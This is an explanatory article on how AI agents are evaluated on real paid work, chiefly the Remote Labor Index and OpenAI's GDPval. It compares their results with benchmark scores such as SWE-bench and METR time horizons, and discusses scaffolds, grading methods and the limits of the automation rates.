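# Evaluations of AI agents on real paid work, and how their results compare with benchmark scores

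## Benchmark scores, agents and what counts as automation

Evaluations of AI agents on real paid work give an AI system a task that people do for a living, such as a freelance design commission, a legal memo or a repair to a live software project. Human experts, and sometimes programs, then judge the result. AI companies and independent research groups have built several such tests since 2025, partly because older tests no longer distinguished good systems from better ones. Most models did poorly on MMLU, an undergraduate-level exam, when it appeared in 2020, but by autumn 2024 models such as GPT-4o were close to acing it, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. The leading models also gained 30 percentage points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test designed to be difficult for AI and favourable to human experts. Stanford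 HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes tests that were meant to challenge models for years but stopped doing so within months.

An AI system that scores high on exams may be unable to do work that a client would pay for. Newer evaluations test this directly, and their results have ranged from almost no success to near-parity with human experts.

### Agents and scaffolds

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools (files, code, a browser, a desktop) so that it can carry out a task in many steps. The model receives an instruction and writes a command, for example to open a spreadsheet. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the result as text or a screenshot. The model uses that result to write the next command, and the loop continues until the model signals that the task is finished or reaches a limit on time or money.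 Researchers call the software that supplies the tools, the loop and the memory of earlier steps a scaffold or harness.

The same model can get different scores in different scaffolds. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on 240 paid freelance projects. It produced acceptable work on 1.7% of them through a command line, where the model types instructions as text, and on 0.8% through a desktop with a mouse and keyboard. That is about four projects against two, too few to rank the scaffolds with any confidence.

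Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance, including the scaffold, budget, time limit and retries. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) suspected that the first freelance tests had elicited too little. Each agent had one hour for projects that had taken professionals 29 hours on average. Much of the relevant software was missing, and the Linux desktop could not run Photoshop. The testers later extended the time limit considerably and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, still scored only 4%. The poor set-up therefore explains only part of the early failure. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, by July 2026 the limit was 24 hours per project, and a second agent reviewed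 the first one's work as a demanding client would.

A score from a weak set-up shows the minimum a model can do, but gives little indication of how much more it could do with a better set-up. Scores are also harder to compare over time, because a rise may come partly from a better model and partly from testers who have learned to run models well.

### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. In most agent benchmarks, the designers make each task self-contained, so the agent can find everything it needs in the files or on the web. They state clearly what the result should be, and a program checks the agent's result without a human judge.

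SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, follows this method closely. Each task gives the agent a report of a real bug in an open-source project and the code as it stood before the fix. The agent edits the code, and the benchmark then runs tests that the agent has not seen. The task counts as solved if the tests pass, and the score is the share of tasks solved. Anyone can cheaply repeat the procedure on a new model, and every model is scored on the same tasks by the same rule.

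The recipe also leaves out much of what makes ordinary work difficult. Brand and Burnham point out that the agent in such a test gets one static prompt and hands in one set of outputs, whereas workers go back and forth with a client or manager to find out what the goal is. Workers also have to keep in mind company policies and strategy that no task file mentions. Some designers have tried to restore part of this difficulty. APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law from the company Mercor, scatters the relevant documents among duplicates and half-finished projects. In one task, the agent must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European privacy law, using a folder that also holds material on an unrelated client and other countries' privacy laws. The instruction is still complete, though, and an AI model checks the answer against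 a list of facts.

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure, and it depends on how the score is used. A score of 80% on a programming benchmark is good evidence that a model can repair well-described faults in code that has tests, but much weaker evidence that a company could give the model a programmer's work for a week.

An evaluation of paid work should judge the deliverable, meaning the finished file or files that a client or employer would receive. Several evaluations compare the AI's deliverable with a gold deliverable, which a human professional made for the same brief. Mazeika and colleagues first tried to score deliverables with rubrics, which list separate requirements for a judge to check one at a time. The rubrics often failed to capture whether a project was complete, especially in design, where work could meet every listed requirement and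 still fall short of professional standards. The group switched to a single overall judgement by human evaluators of whether a reasonable client would accept the work in place of the professional's.

### Four questions about one commission

Discussions of automation often conflate four questions: whether the model can pass the check, whether a client would accept the work, whether the tool saves a worker time, and whether a job or task disappears. A hypothetical commission shows how much the answers can differ.

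A trade association of garden centres hires a freelance analyst to write a twelve-page report, due tomorrow evening, on how its members' energy costs have changed over the past year. She has a spreadsheet of survey returns, last year's report and a one-page brief. The work normally takes her eight hours, but this time she gives the files to an agent, which produces a full draft in twenty minutes.

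Suppose a benchmark designer had turned the commission into a test task. A script would check the draft for the sections listed in the brief and compare ten figures with an answer key. The draft has those sections and all ten figures match, so the model would pass.

The client would still send the draft back. The draft blames the rise in costs on a cold winter, but costs rose because the association's two largest members had opened heated greenhouses in March. It also recommends a joint purchasing scheme that the board voted down in the spring. Nobody had put either fact in the brief, because everyone at the association knew them.

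The analyst still finishes in four hours instead of eight. She spends half an hour preparing the files, an hour and a half checking figures, and two hours rewriting the explanation and recommendations. Her job has not disappeared, since the association still needs someone to ring its members, notice the greenhouses and answer for the report if a number turns out wrong.

If the draft had contained a plausible error that took her six hours to trace, the agent would have slowed her down. AI tools can slow down skilled people. In a 2025 randomized trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, experienced software developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. AI can also create work for other people. In a survey of 1,150 US workers by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab, 40% had received low-quality AI-generated work in the previous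 month that they or a colleague then had to redo (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). The survey counts only what went wrong, so it cannot show whether AI saved these organisations time overall, but it shows why measurements of time saved must include the people who receive the work.

The gap between a task and a job is even larger. Ethan Mollick notes in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that using a computer is just one task among many in most jobs. Brand and Burnham similarly argue that even very high scores on the benchmarks they reviewed would imply that workers delegate more and spend more of their day planning and checking, as programmers have begun to do, not that whole professions run without people.

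Jobs can disappear without any agent doing one alone. An analyst who works twice as fast with an agent may stop hiring a junior assistant. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) looked for such effects in 34.8 million US job postings. It treats a company as exposed to AI agents if its share price tends to move with the weekly volume of agent use. Companies with one standard deviation more exposure had 2.11% lower growth in postings over the next six months, and the decline was concentrated in non-senior jobs. Share prices are an indirect measure of exposure, and a posting is not the same as a job. Still, the study provides evidence about whether jobs disappear, which benchmark scores cannot.

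The word "automation" can mean several things. In the Remote Labor Index, a test on freelance projects by Mazeika and colleagues, the automation rate is the share of projects in which trained human evaluators judge the AI's deliverable at least as good as the professional's. The rate estimates how often a client would accept the AI's work, not how much work people have actually handed to AI.

### Time horizons

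METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time skilled people need for the task. To estimate it, METR finds out these times for many tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

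Suppose a model has even odds of success on a task that takes a person four hours, and its odds halve each time the task length doubles. On a one-hour task its odds are four to one, or 80%. On a sixteen-hour task they are one to four, or 20%. This model has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a human. The model may finish in ten minutes, or work all night and fail. Users can't safely hand over four-hour tasks to a model with this horizon, because half of them will go wrong and the user has to find out which ones. Even the 80% horizon overstates the length of task that can be left unchecked, since one in five tasks of that length will still fail.

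The measure is also based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. When the Center for AI Safety tested this on the Remote Labor Index, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the human time increased. Current models failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours. A time horizon measured on software tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how well AI does on a mixed set of freelance jobs.

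### High scores and rejected projects

In autumn 2025 the same models scored far higher on benchmarks than on paid freelance work. Anthropic reported in September that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 77.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A month later Mazeika and colleagues reported that the same model had produced acceptable work on 2.1% of the freelance projects in their test, and that the best agent had reached 2.5%. That figure is now badly out of date, as the leaderboard of 10 November 2026 puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), a Dutch news report.

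The two questions are why the scores differed so much in 2025 and how much of the difference remains after the freelance score rose more than sixteenfold in a year. The evidence comes from evaluations with different tasks and judges.

In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators compare AI deliverables with work that freelancers had already sold to clients. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations with tasks that professionals wrote for the test. Its expert graders did not know whether a person or an AI had done each piece of work, and they rated the best model of autumn 2025 close to parity with human professionals.

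METR has analysed how "messiness", its word for features of real tasks such as unclear goals and scattered information, affects agents' success. Other work examines whether a software project's maintainers would accept code that passes automatic tests. METR's 2025 trial directly measured developers' working time with and without AI tools, but a repeat of the trial gave no reliable estimate.

Tests of whole assignments came later. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. GDPx and Agents' Last Exam also test whole assignments. Those in Agents' Last Exam take several steps, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports scores on it that give partial credit for unfinished work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a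 joint study with the freelance platform Upwork published in November 2026, found shifting demand for freelance services and larger budgets for projects that involve AI.

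## The Remote Labor Index: paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index contains 240 freelance projects, most of which a client had already paid a professional to do. Each project has a brief, a folder of input files and the professional's deliverable. An agent receives the brief and the files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues built the index at the Center for AI Safety, a US organisation that warns about the risks of AI, and the data company Scale AI.

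### Choosing the projects

The group began with the list of 64 kinds of work on Upwork, an online marketplace where clients hire freelancers, and removed those that did not suit a repeatable test. Local photography requires someone to be there in person, tutoring requires a conversation with the client, and project management requires a team. Search-engine optimisation takes too long to show results for evaluators to judge it on the spot. The group also dropped most legal work because the files contain personal information, and dropped work that evaluators could not inspect in a web browser, such as desktop applications. This left either 43 or 45 kinds of work; the paper gives both numbers.

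Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing and related categories because AI systems could already do many of those projects, so including them would have added little information. They did not remove individual projects from other categories for this reason.

The group then advertised a job in each remaining category and asked the freelancers it hired for samples of past work. The 358 freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork and earned an average of $23,364 there. They received an average of $41 per project and supplied 550 projects, of which 207 remained after checking. The group also took 33 projects from people who had published their work online and agreed to its use, and 7 from freelancers whose specialities were not on Upwork's list or who made something to order. These counts add up to 247, not 240, and the paper does not explain the difference.

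The group prepared the projects in several rounds. It gave every brief the same three parts (the work, the material provided, the deliverables) and kept close to the client's own wording where it could. It blurred clients' faces and replaced company names and logos with invented ones. It kept a project only if the brief and files contained everything a person would need and the professional's deliverable fulfilled the brief. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

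The group published ten projects and kept the other 230 private so that developers could not train their models on them. According to the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, only the private projects count towards official scores. However, the published percentages fit a total of 240 projects better. For example, 2.08% is 5 projects out of 240, but it doesn't match any whole number of projects out of 230.

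The professionals reported an average of 28.9 hours per project and a median of 11.5. The average price was about $633 and the median $200. A few very large projects raise the averages. The longest took 450 hours, and the most expensive cost $22,500. Altogether the projects took more than 6,000 hours and cost $143,991.

These prices and times are uncertain because freelancers reported them from memory or their own records, and some prices are estimates of the cost of redoing the work. Prices are available for 95% of the projects and times for 84%. Mazeika and colleagues compared the hours with those for 275 jobs by a random sample of Upwork freelancers and found a similar average. Price and time also have a correlation of 0.785 on logarithmic scales, which Brand and Burnham take as a sign that the hours are somewhat realistic. But the same person usually supplied both numbers, so a freelancer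 who exaggerated one may well have exaggerated the other.

### Judging a deliverable

Evaluators work on a web page that can display dozens of file formats, including spreadsheets, videos and architectural drawings. They read the brief, look through the input files and the professional's deliverable, and then examine the agent's. Each evaluator gives the agent's deliverable one of three ratings and writes down the reason:

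1. It does not satisfy the brief as well as the professional's deliverable, or its quality is much lower, so a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. A reasonable client would accept it, and it is better overall than the professional's.

Three evaluators rate each deliverable and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects with a rating of 2 or 3.

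The "reasonable client" is meant to keep personal taste out of the decision. The instructions ask evaluators to imagine that they commissioned the work. They also ask evaluators to treat small faults equally, so an agent must not lose for leaving out something unimportant that the professional also left out. Evaluators have up to 20 minutes and took 11.4 on average in 2025. They can stop as soon as they find a fault that makes the work unusable. Jones reported that the panel had 40 judges.

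Unlike the graders in GDPval, the evaluators know which deliverable came from the AI. They are trained to spot common AI faults, such as nonsensical text in images or a building that looks different from one picture to the next. This helps them find faults that a client would discover later. It could also make them stricter with the AI than with a person, and the study included no blind comparison to check.

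Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they agree on which deliverables are good enough, because they rejected almost everything. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of deliverables at random would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work improved, because faults would be harder to spot. Scale Labs still gave the 94.4% figure in July 2026, when the best score was six times higher.

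The group also rechecked every deliverable that evaluators had accepted. To find good work that evaluators had wrongly rejected, two of the paper's authors judged 50 randomly chosen deliverables and found no such mistakes. With 95% confidence, that result rules out a mistake rate above 5.8%. A rate of 5.8% across 240 projects would mean 14 wrongly rejected deliverables, more than twice the best agent's six successes. The best agent's true success rate could therefore be several times the measured 2.5%.

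### Other measures in the paper

In the automation rate, an almost acceptable deliverable counts the same as an empty folder, so the Remote Labor Index also compares agents with each other. Evaluators look at two AI deliverables for the same project and choose the one that is closer to acceptable, or the better one if both are acceptable. A statistical model turns these choices into Elo scores, a rating best known from chess. The professionals' score is fixed at 1,000, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In October 2025 the best agent had 509 points and the worst 411, so the best would have beaten the worst with odds of about 1.8 to 1.

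Evaluators agreed less often on these choices. Their verdicts matched 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In most disagreements, one evaluator picked a winner and another called a tie. Evaluators picked opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases.

"Dollars earned" adds up what the professionals charged for the projects that an agent completed. "Autoflation" measures how much cheaper the whole set of projects becomes if a client uses the cheapest acceptable option for each one:

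autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable costs) ÷ (sum of the professionals' prices)

Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and an agent completes only the $100 project acceptably, for $2. The three now cost $902 instead of $1,000, so autoflation is 9.8%. If the agent had completed only the $700 project for $2, autoflation would be 69.8%. The automation rate would be one in three in both cases.

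### The results of October 2025

The group tested six agents. Manus and ChatGPT agent are finished products with their own scaffolds, while the other models ran in scaffolds supplied by the group. The project counts below were calculated from the percentages.

| Agent | Accepted projects | Automation rate | Dollars earned (of $143,991) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 |
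| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 |

Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned 1.2% of the money. Its accepted projects had cost clients less than $300 on average, compared with $633 for all projects.

Most of the accepted work was audio or images. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated vocals from accompaniment, and joined voice recordings to intro and outro music. Manus made two Halloween advertisements for a food company from its recipe photos. Agents also succeeded at some reports and at interactive charts, which need only code.

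To find out why the rest failed, Mazeika and colleagues grouped the written reasons from about 400 evaluations. A deliverable could have several faults, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Fault | Share of deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Some failures were crude. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes. Others produced childlike drawings made of a few basic shapes, or floor plans that did not match the client's sketch. The researchers thought many of these failures happened because agents could not check their own work and fix mistakes, especially when checking meant watching a video or playing a game.

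### One commission: a ring

In one project, a client wants to replace the emerald-cut (roughly rectangular) stone in an engagement ring with a marquise cut, a long oval with pointed ends. The agent receives a photo of the ring and a table of its specifications. It must deliver a new 3D model and photorealistic images in rose gold and yellow gold.

The prongs, the small metal claws that hold the stone, have to fit the new stone's outline without changing the parts of the ring that the client wants to keep. The images should be renders, which software computes from the 3D model, so a client who approves one can expect a ring of that shape.

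Scale AI's *The Remote Labor Index*, a post about the first results, describes how one agent handled a similar ring commission in 2025. The client wanted a change to an existing design, but the agent ignored the file it had received and submitted two new images from an image generator. The images looked amateurish and showed two different rings, but even better ones would not have met the client's request.

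The post concludes from such failures that agents were generally good at making things from scratch but bad at editing and at following precise briefs with many steps. That fits the accepted projects of 2025, which were mostly logos, advertisements and sound effects.

By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could produce a recognisable marquise ring, both as a 3D model and as images. The Center for AI Safety considered the ring much better than earlier attempts, but the work still did not meet the standard. Up close, the prongs were simple rounded shapes that a professional would not deliver.

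The automation rate counts both Fable 5's ring and the two mismatched pictures of 2025 as failures. This may partly explain why the score could later rise so fast. When many deliverables are almost good enough, a modest improvement can make a large number of them acceptable at once.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Manus had the highest score, 2.5%, when the index came out. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored 3.75%, and Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Cowork, scored 4.17%, which was still the highest score in February 2026.

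In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety published three new results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached about 16%. Fable 5's score was first published as 16.1%, or 35 accepted projects out of 218. Evaluators had not scored the other 22 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. If Fable 5 had failed all 22, its rate would have been 14.6%, still far ahead of the others. The published figure is now 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240 projects.

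Newer models did not always score higher. In a 23 July copy of the Scale Labs leaderboard, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was near the bottom of 15 entries with 1.25%, below the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports the latest scores, from the leaderboard of 10 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 41.3%, almost twice the 21.3% of the next model, Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has 20.8%, Claude Fable 5.1 17.9% and Google's Gemini model Argon 17.1%.

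Scale Labs gives no confidence intervals for these rates, so the table below adds a 95% interval to each record. The interval is the range of underlying success rates that would fit the observed count reasonably well if the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work.

| Date | Best model | Automation rate | Accepted projects | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 1–5% |
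| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | 2–7% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | about 38 | 12–21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 35–48% |

The intervals for the first two records overlap, so the early rise could have been chance, but the rises in July and November are much too large for that. Only one project separates Opus 5.5 from GPT-6 Astra, so their order isn't meaningful.

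The intervals account only for chance variation in which projects were included, not for evaluator errors or differences between these projects and freelance work in general.

### Better models and better set-ups

The group changed the test conditions as well as the models. The first round had a one-hour limit for agents on a desktop and a spending limit of $30 per project. Agents spent $2.34 on average, so the spending limit was not the constraint.

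Agents without a desktop also received tools for generating images, speech and video, and their instructions strongly encouraged them to use these. Brand and Burnham noted that when an agent uses a video generator, its videos have the generator's weaknesses, such as garbled text. A failed video project might therefore reflect the generator's limits more than those of the model running the agent.

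For the July 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, the companies' own coding tools, and also let the agents click and type in ordinary programs. The agents worked on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, including Blender for 3D work, GIMP for images, Kdenlive for video and MuseScore for sheet music. Within the 24-hour limit, they could use a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one.

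The critic agent opens the files, takes screenshots and compares them with the brief. The working agent then revises its work until the critic approves it or the money runs out. Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that agents failed to notice their own mistakes, and the critic is meant to address this weakness. The Center for AI Safety reported that the critic improved results, but did not publish scores with and without it.

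The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose higher price would otherwise have stopped many of its projects early. These limits are large compared with what some clients paid, since the median project cost $200. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on every project and succeeded on 15.8% of them, each accepted deliverable would have cost about $950 in computing, well above the average human price of $633. Actual spending was lower, because the group set the limits so that most projects would not reach them. Still, a high automation rate does not guarantee cheap work, and a client would also have to pay someone to check which deliverables were acceptable.

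The July leaderboard has no model that ran under both sets of conditions, so the effect of the models cannot be separated from that of the set-up. The closest comparison is between Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 3.75% in an early version of the improved set-up, and the older and smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 2.08% in the first round. The difference is four projects, and both the model and the set-up changed.

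The July results are more informative because all three models had the same kind of set-up. Fable 5 completed about two and a half times as many projects as GPT-5.5 and almost twice as many as Opus 4.8. Fable 5's larger budget is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since it mainly made up for the model's higher price. The November results suggest the same. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 belong to the same line of models, yet one scored 17.9% and the other 41.3%. Welingelichte Kringen reports that the November test also had a 24-hour limit, but doesn't give the budget amount.

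Better models therefore probably account for most of the rise since July. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from both better models and changes in the set-up, and nobody has published a test that shows how much the set-up contributed. Running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with 24 hours and a critic would largely answer that.

### Does the score double every three months?

According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety wrote on X in November that the score doubles every three months and that AI might soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The doubling claim is correct on average, since the published score rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, slightly more than four doublings, in a little over twelve months.

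The record rose unevenly. It grew by two thirds between October and February (a doubling time of almost five months), then nearly quadrupled by July (a doubling time of about two and a half months), and grew another 2.6-fold by November.

The starting rate is also uncertain, because it is based on six projects. The average doubling time was a little over two months if the true rate in October 2025 was 1%, and about four months if it was 5%. The starting date is uncertain too, because Manus produced most of its deliverables in June 2025, four months before the results appeared. Counting from June also gives a doubling time of about four months.

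A percentage cannot keep doubling, as Welingelichte Kringen pointed out. One more doubling would bring the score to 83% in February 2027, and another would take it past 100%. Tracking the odds of success avoids this problem, because odds have no upper limit. The odds rose from 1 success for every 39 failures in October 2025 to 99 successes for 141 failures in November 2026, doubling about every 2.6 months. If that continued, the score would be about 61% in February 2027.

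Both forecasts fit past results reasonably well but differ by more than 20 percentage points within three months. Neither accounts for the change in the set-up, which may have raised the scores but cannot raise them again in the same way. The remaining projects may also be harder than those AI has already completed.

### An AI judge that was too generous

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it. It built a judge from a leading AI model that could open both deliverables in real applications, inspect them and decide whether a client would accept the AI's work. The judge needed a threshold, meaning a level of quality above which it would accept. The group chose one threshold that made the judge's overall acceptance rate match that of the human evaluators, 3.3%, across four older models. It then tried the judge on two newer ones:

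| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted 15. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The group concluded that such a judge can show which model is better, but not how many projects a model can complete.

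The match on the older models shows only that the threshold was right for those models. A rate of 3.3% on four models means about 32 accepted deliverables out of 960, so the group had few examples of acceptable work to calibrate with. Most of the older work had obvious faults, so the judge had been tested on few deliverables that looked good but were not acceptable.

One example of such work is GPT-5.5's attempt at a project to redesign an apartment. The client provided a scanned floor plan, photos and measurements, and asked for a clean floor plan, several furniture layouts, realistic pictures of a new bathroom and a 3D source file. GPT-5.5's picture of the bathroom looked convincing, but it came from an image generator. The 3D model that should have produced it was a malformed shape with no surface materials, and a client could not have used it to move a wall or view the room from another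 angle.

A judge has to open the 3D file in suitable software and look around to notice this. The Center for AI Safety argued that an AI judge is bad at this because using professional software is among the things agents do worst. The judge therefore misses the same faults as the agent that made the work. This explanation is plausible, but the group did not test it against simpler ones, such as a badly placed threshold.

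The experiment treats the human ratings as correct, but human evaluators also have limits. In 2025 they spent about eleven minutes on each deliverable, which was enough when most faults were glaring. A polished deliverable with a fault deep in one of its files takes longer to check. Recent scores will be too high if evaluators miss more faults as the work gets better, or too low if they are too strict with work they know is AI-made. The paper's audit covers only the 2025 models.

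### How well the projects represent freelance work

The choice of projects strongly affects the score. Evaluators must be able to view or listen to every deliverable in a browser, and Brand and Burnham consider this the main reason the index leans towards multimedia work. The largest categories include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture. AI models have generally been weaker at this kind of work than at text.

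Excluding writing also lowered the result, because the group left out work that AI already did well. For example, if writing had made up a fifth of the projects, and agents had passed 60% of those and 2.5% of the rest, the first result would have been 14% instead of 2.5%. The size of the real effect is unknown, but the 2.5% figure was not an estimate of how much freelance work AI could do.

Mazeika and colleagues defend the mix of projects by comparing it with Upwork as a whole, where software, research and writing make up only part of the work. Their comparison counts the categories Upwork lists, not the jobs in each, and they acknowledge that a count of jobs would include more software. The comparison therefore shows that the index covers many kinds of work, but not that it covers them in the right proportions. The proportions matter because success depended on the kind of work and did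 not fall as the hours a project took humans increased.

Other exclusions make the index easier for AI than real freelancing. No project requires a team or involves a client who changes their mind. The agents' instructions told them, "Do not ask any questions." The freelancers supplied the briefs after finishing the work, and Mazeika and colleagues then checked that nothing was missing, so an agent starts with a clearer description than the freelancer may have had. However, agents get no client feedback on a first draft, which might have rescued some of the rejected work. The researchers acknowledge that an AI with a score of 100% could still do worse than people at the kinds of work they left out.

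The professionals' success rate is 100% because the group kept a project only if the professional's deliverable was good enough for a client to accept. Freelancers sometimes miss deadlines, misunderstand briefs or deliver work that clients reject. If the group had given the same 240 briefs to a second set of freelancers, with no questions allowed, some would certainly have failed. The gap between 41.3% and 100% is therefore larger than the gap between Fable 5.2 and an ordinary freelancer, but nobody has measured by how much.

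The freelancers also chose which of their past projects to sell. People usually pick good samples of their work and may avoid jobs that went badly or ended in a dispute, which would raise the standard the AI has to meet. The low payment could have had the opposite effect if freelancers offered small, old jobs they no longer cared about. Brand and Burnham had similar doubts about whether $41 was enough to get realistic material, although they found the ten public projects reasonable.

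## GDPval: professional tasks judged against an expert's work

GDPval is OpenAI's test of computer-based professional work in 44 occupations. For each task, an experienced professional writes a request and produces a deliverable. A model then attempts the same request, and other professionals from that occupation compare the two results without knowing which came from the AI. OpenAI published the test in September 2025. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found in *GDPval* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. The first Remote Labor Index results, published a month later, gave a very different impression, as the best agent completed 2.5% of its projects.

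### Choosing the occupations and writing the tasks

GDPval is named after gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each accounted for more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024: real estate, government, manufacturing, professional services, health care, finance, retail, wholesale and information. In each sector, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. Total wages depend on the number of workers as well as their pay, so the list includes order clerks and medical secretaries alongside lawyers and financial managers.

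GDPval identified digital occupations using O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. GPT-4o classified every task as digital or not. GDPval then weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency, and counted an occupation as digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total weight. The list has 44 occupations, with four in retail and five in each of the other eight sectors. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

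Some occupations that meet the 60% threshold still involve a good deal of physical work. They include registered nurses, pharmacists and police supervisors, but GDPval tests only the work they do at a computer. Tasks for nurses may include writing a care plan, but none involve looking after a patient.

The professionals who wrote the tasks needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average. Fewer than one in ten applicants passed the selection, which included a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Each professional supplied a request and a deliverable, and about two thirds of the requests came with reference files. OpenAI explained in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) that the deliverable is either a real piece of work or "a similarly constructed" one. Brand and Burnham consider the Remote Labor Index more realistic in this respect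 because its projects come from past freelance work.

An OpenAI model then checked every task for possible errors and for requests that looked too simple, such as five minutes of work. Each task also received at least three human reviews, and five on average. A general reviewer checked that the task met the project's requirements. A reviewer from the same occupation judged whether it was typical of the job and whether a colleague could complete it with the material provided. A third reviewer worked with the author until the task was good enough.

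The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and the 2025 results come from this public set. The median public task takes a professional five hours and is worth $175 at the occupation's median wage. A few very long tasks raise the average, which the paper gives as 9.5 hours in a summary table and 404 minutes (6.7 hours) in its cost analysis, without explaining the difference.

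GDPval includes 44 occupations, but its public tasks touch on only 14% of the work tasks in the O*NET data it used (208 of 1,470).

### One task: a manual for golf-club staff

Patwardhan and colleagues (2026) printed one public task on their poster for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The model must act as a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club's secondary membership lets new or prospective members live on the property while they buy or build a house there, and the concierge team manages the reservations.

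The task is to write a standard operating procedure, which sets out the exact steps of a routine job. The task comes with two Word files, one with detailed instructions for making a reservation and one with screenshots. The finished document must be a PDF that covers every step, tool and system, uses the screenshots as illustrations, looks professionally branded and works in print and on screen. The whole team will use it as the official reference.

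The work mostly consists of carefully matching each screenshot to the right step, keeping the steps in order and making sure no picture runs off the page. The model doesn't have to find out how the reservation system works, because someone has already written that down. In a real club, a concierge might first have to sit with a colleague, take the screenshots and ask what happens when two families want the same house.

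### Blind comparison and the win-or-tie rate

A grader from the same occupation receives the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables. The grader ranks them, classifies each AI deliverable as better than, as good as or worse than the human's, and writes down the reasons. A comparison takes over an hour on average. In the 2025 study, each model attempted every public task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

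The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which graders rated the AI's deliverable better than or as good as the human's. If graders prefer the AI in 40 of 100 comparisons, prefer the human in 40 and call 20 ties, the AI's win-or-tie rate is 60% even though neither side is ahead. The ICLR poster treats 50% as parity, which is too low whenever graders award ties.

The comparisons were not perfectly blind because OpenAI removed model names from the files but left the style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An experienced grader may have recognised some of the AI work, though it is unclear whether this helped or hurt the models.

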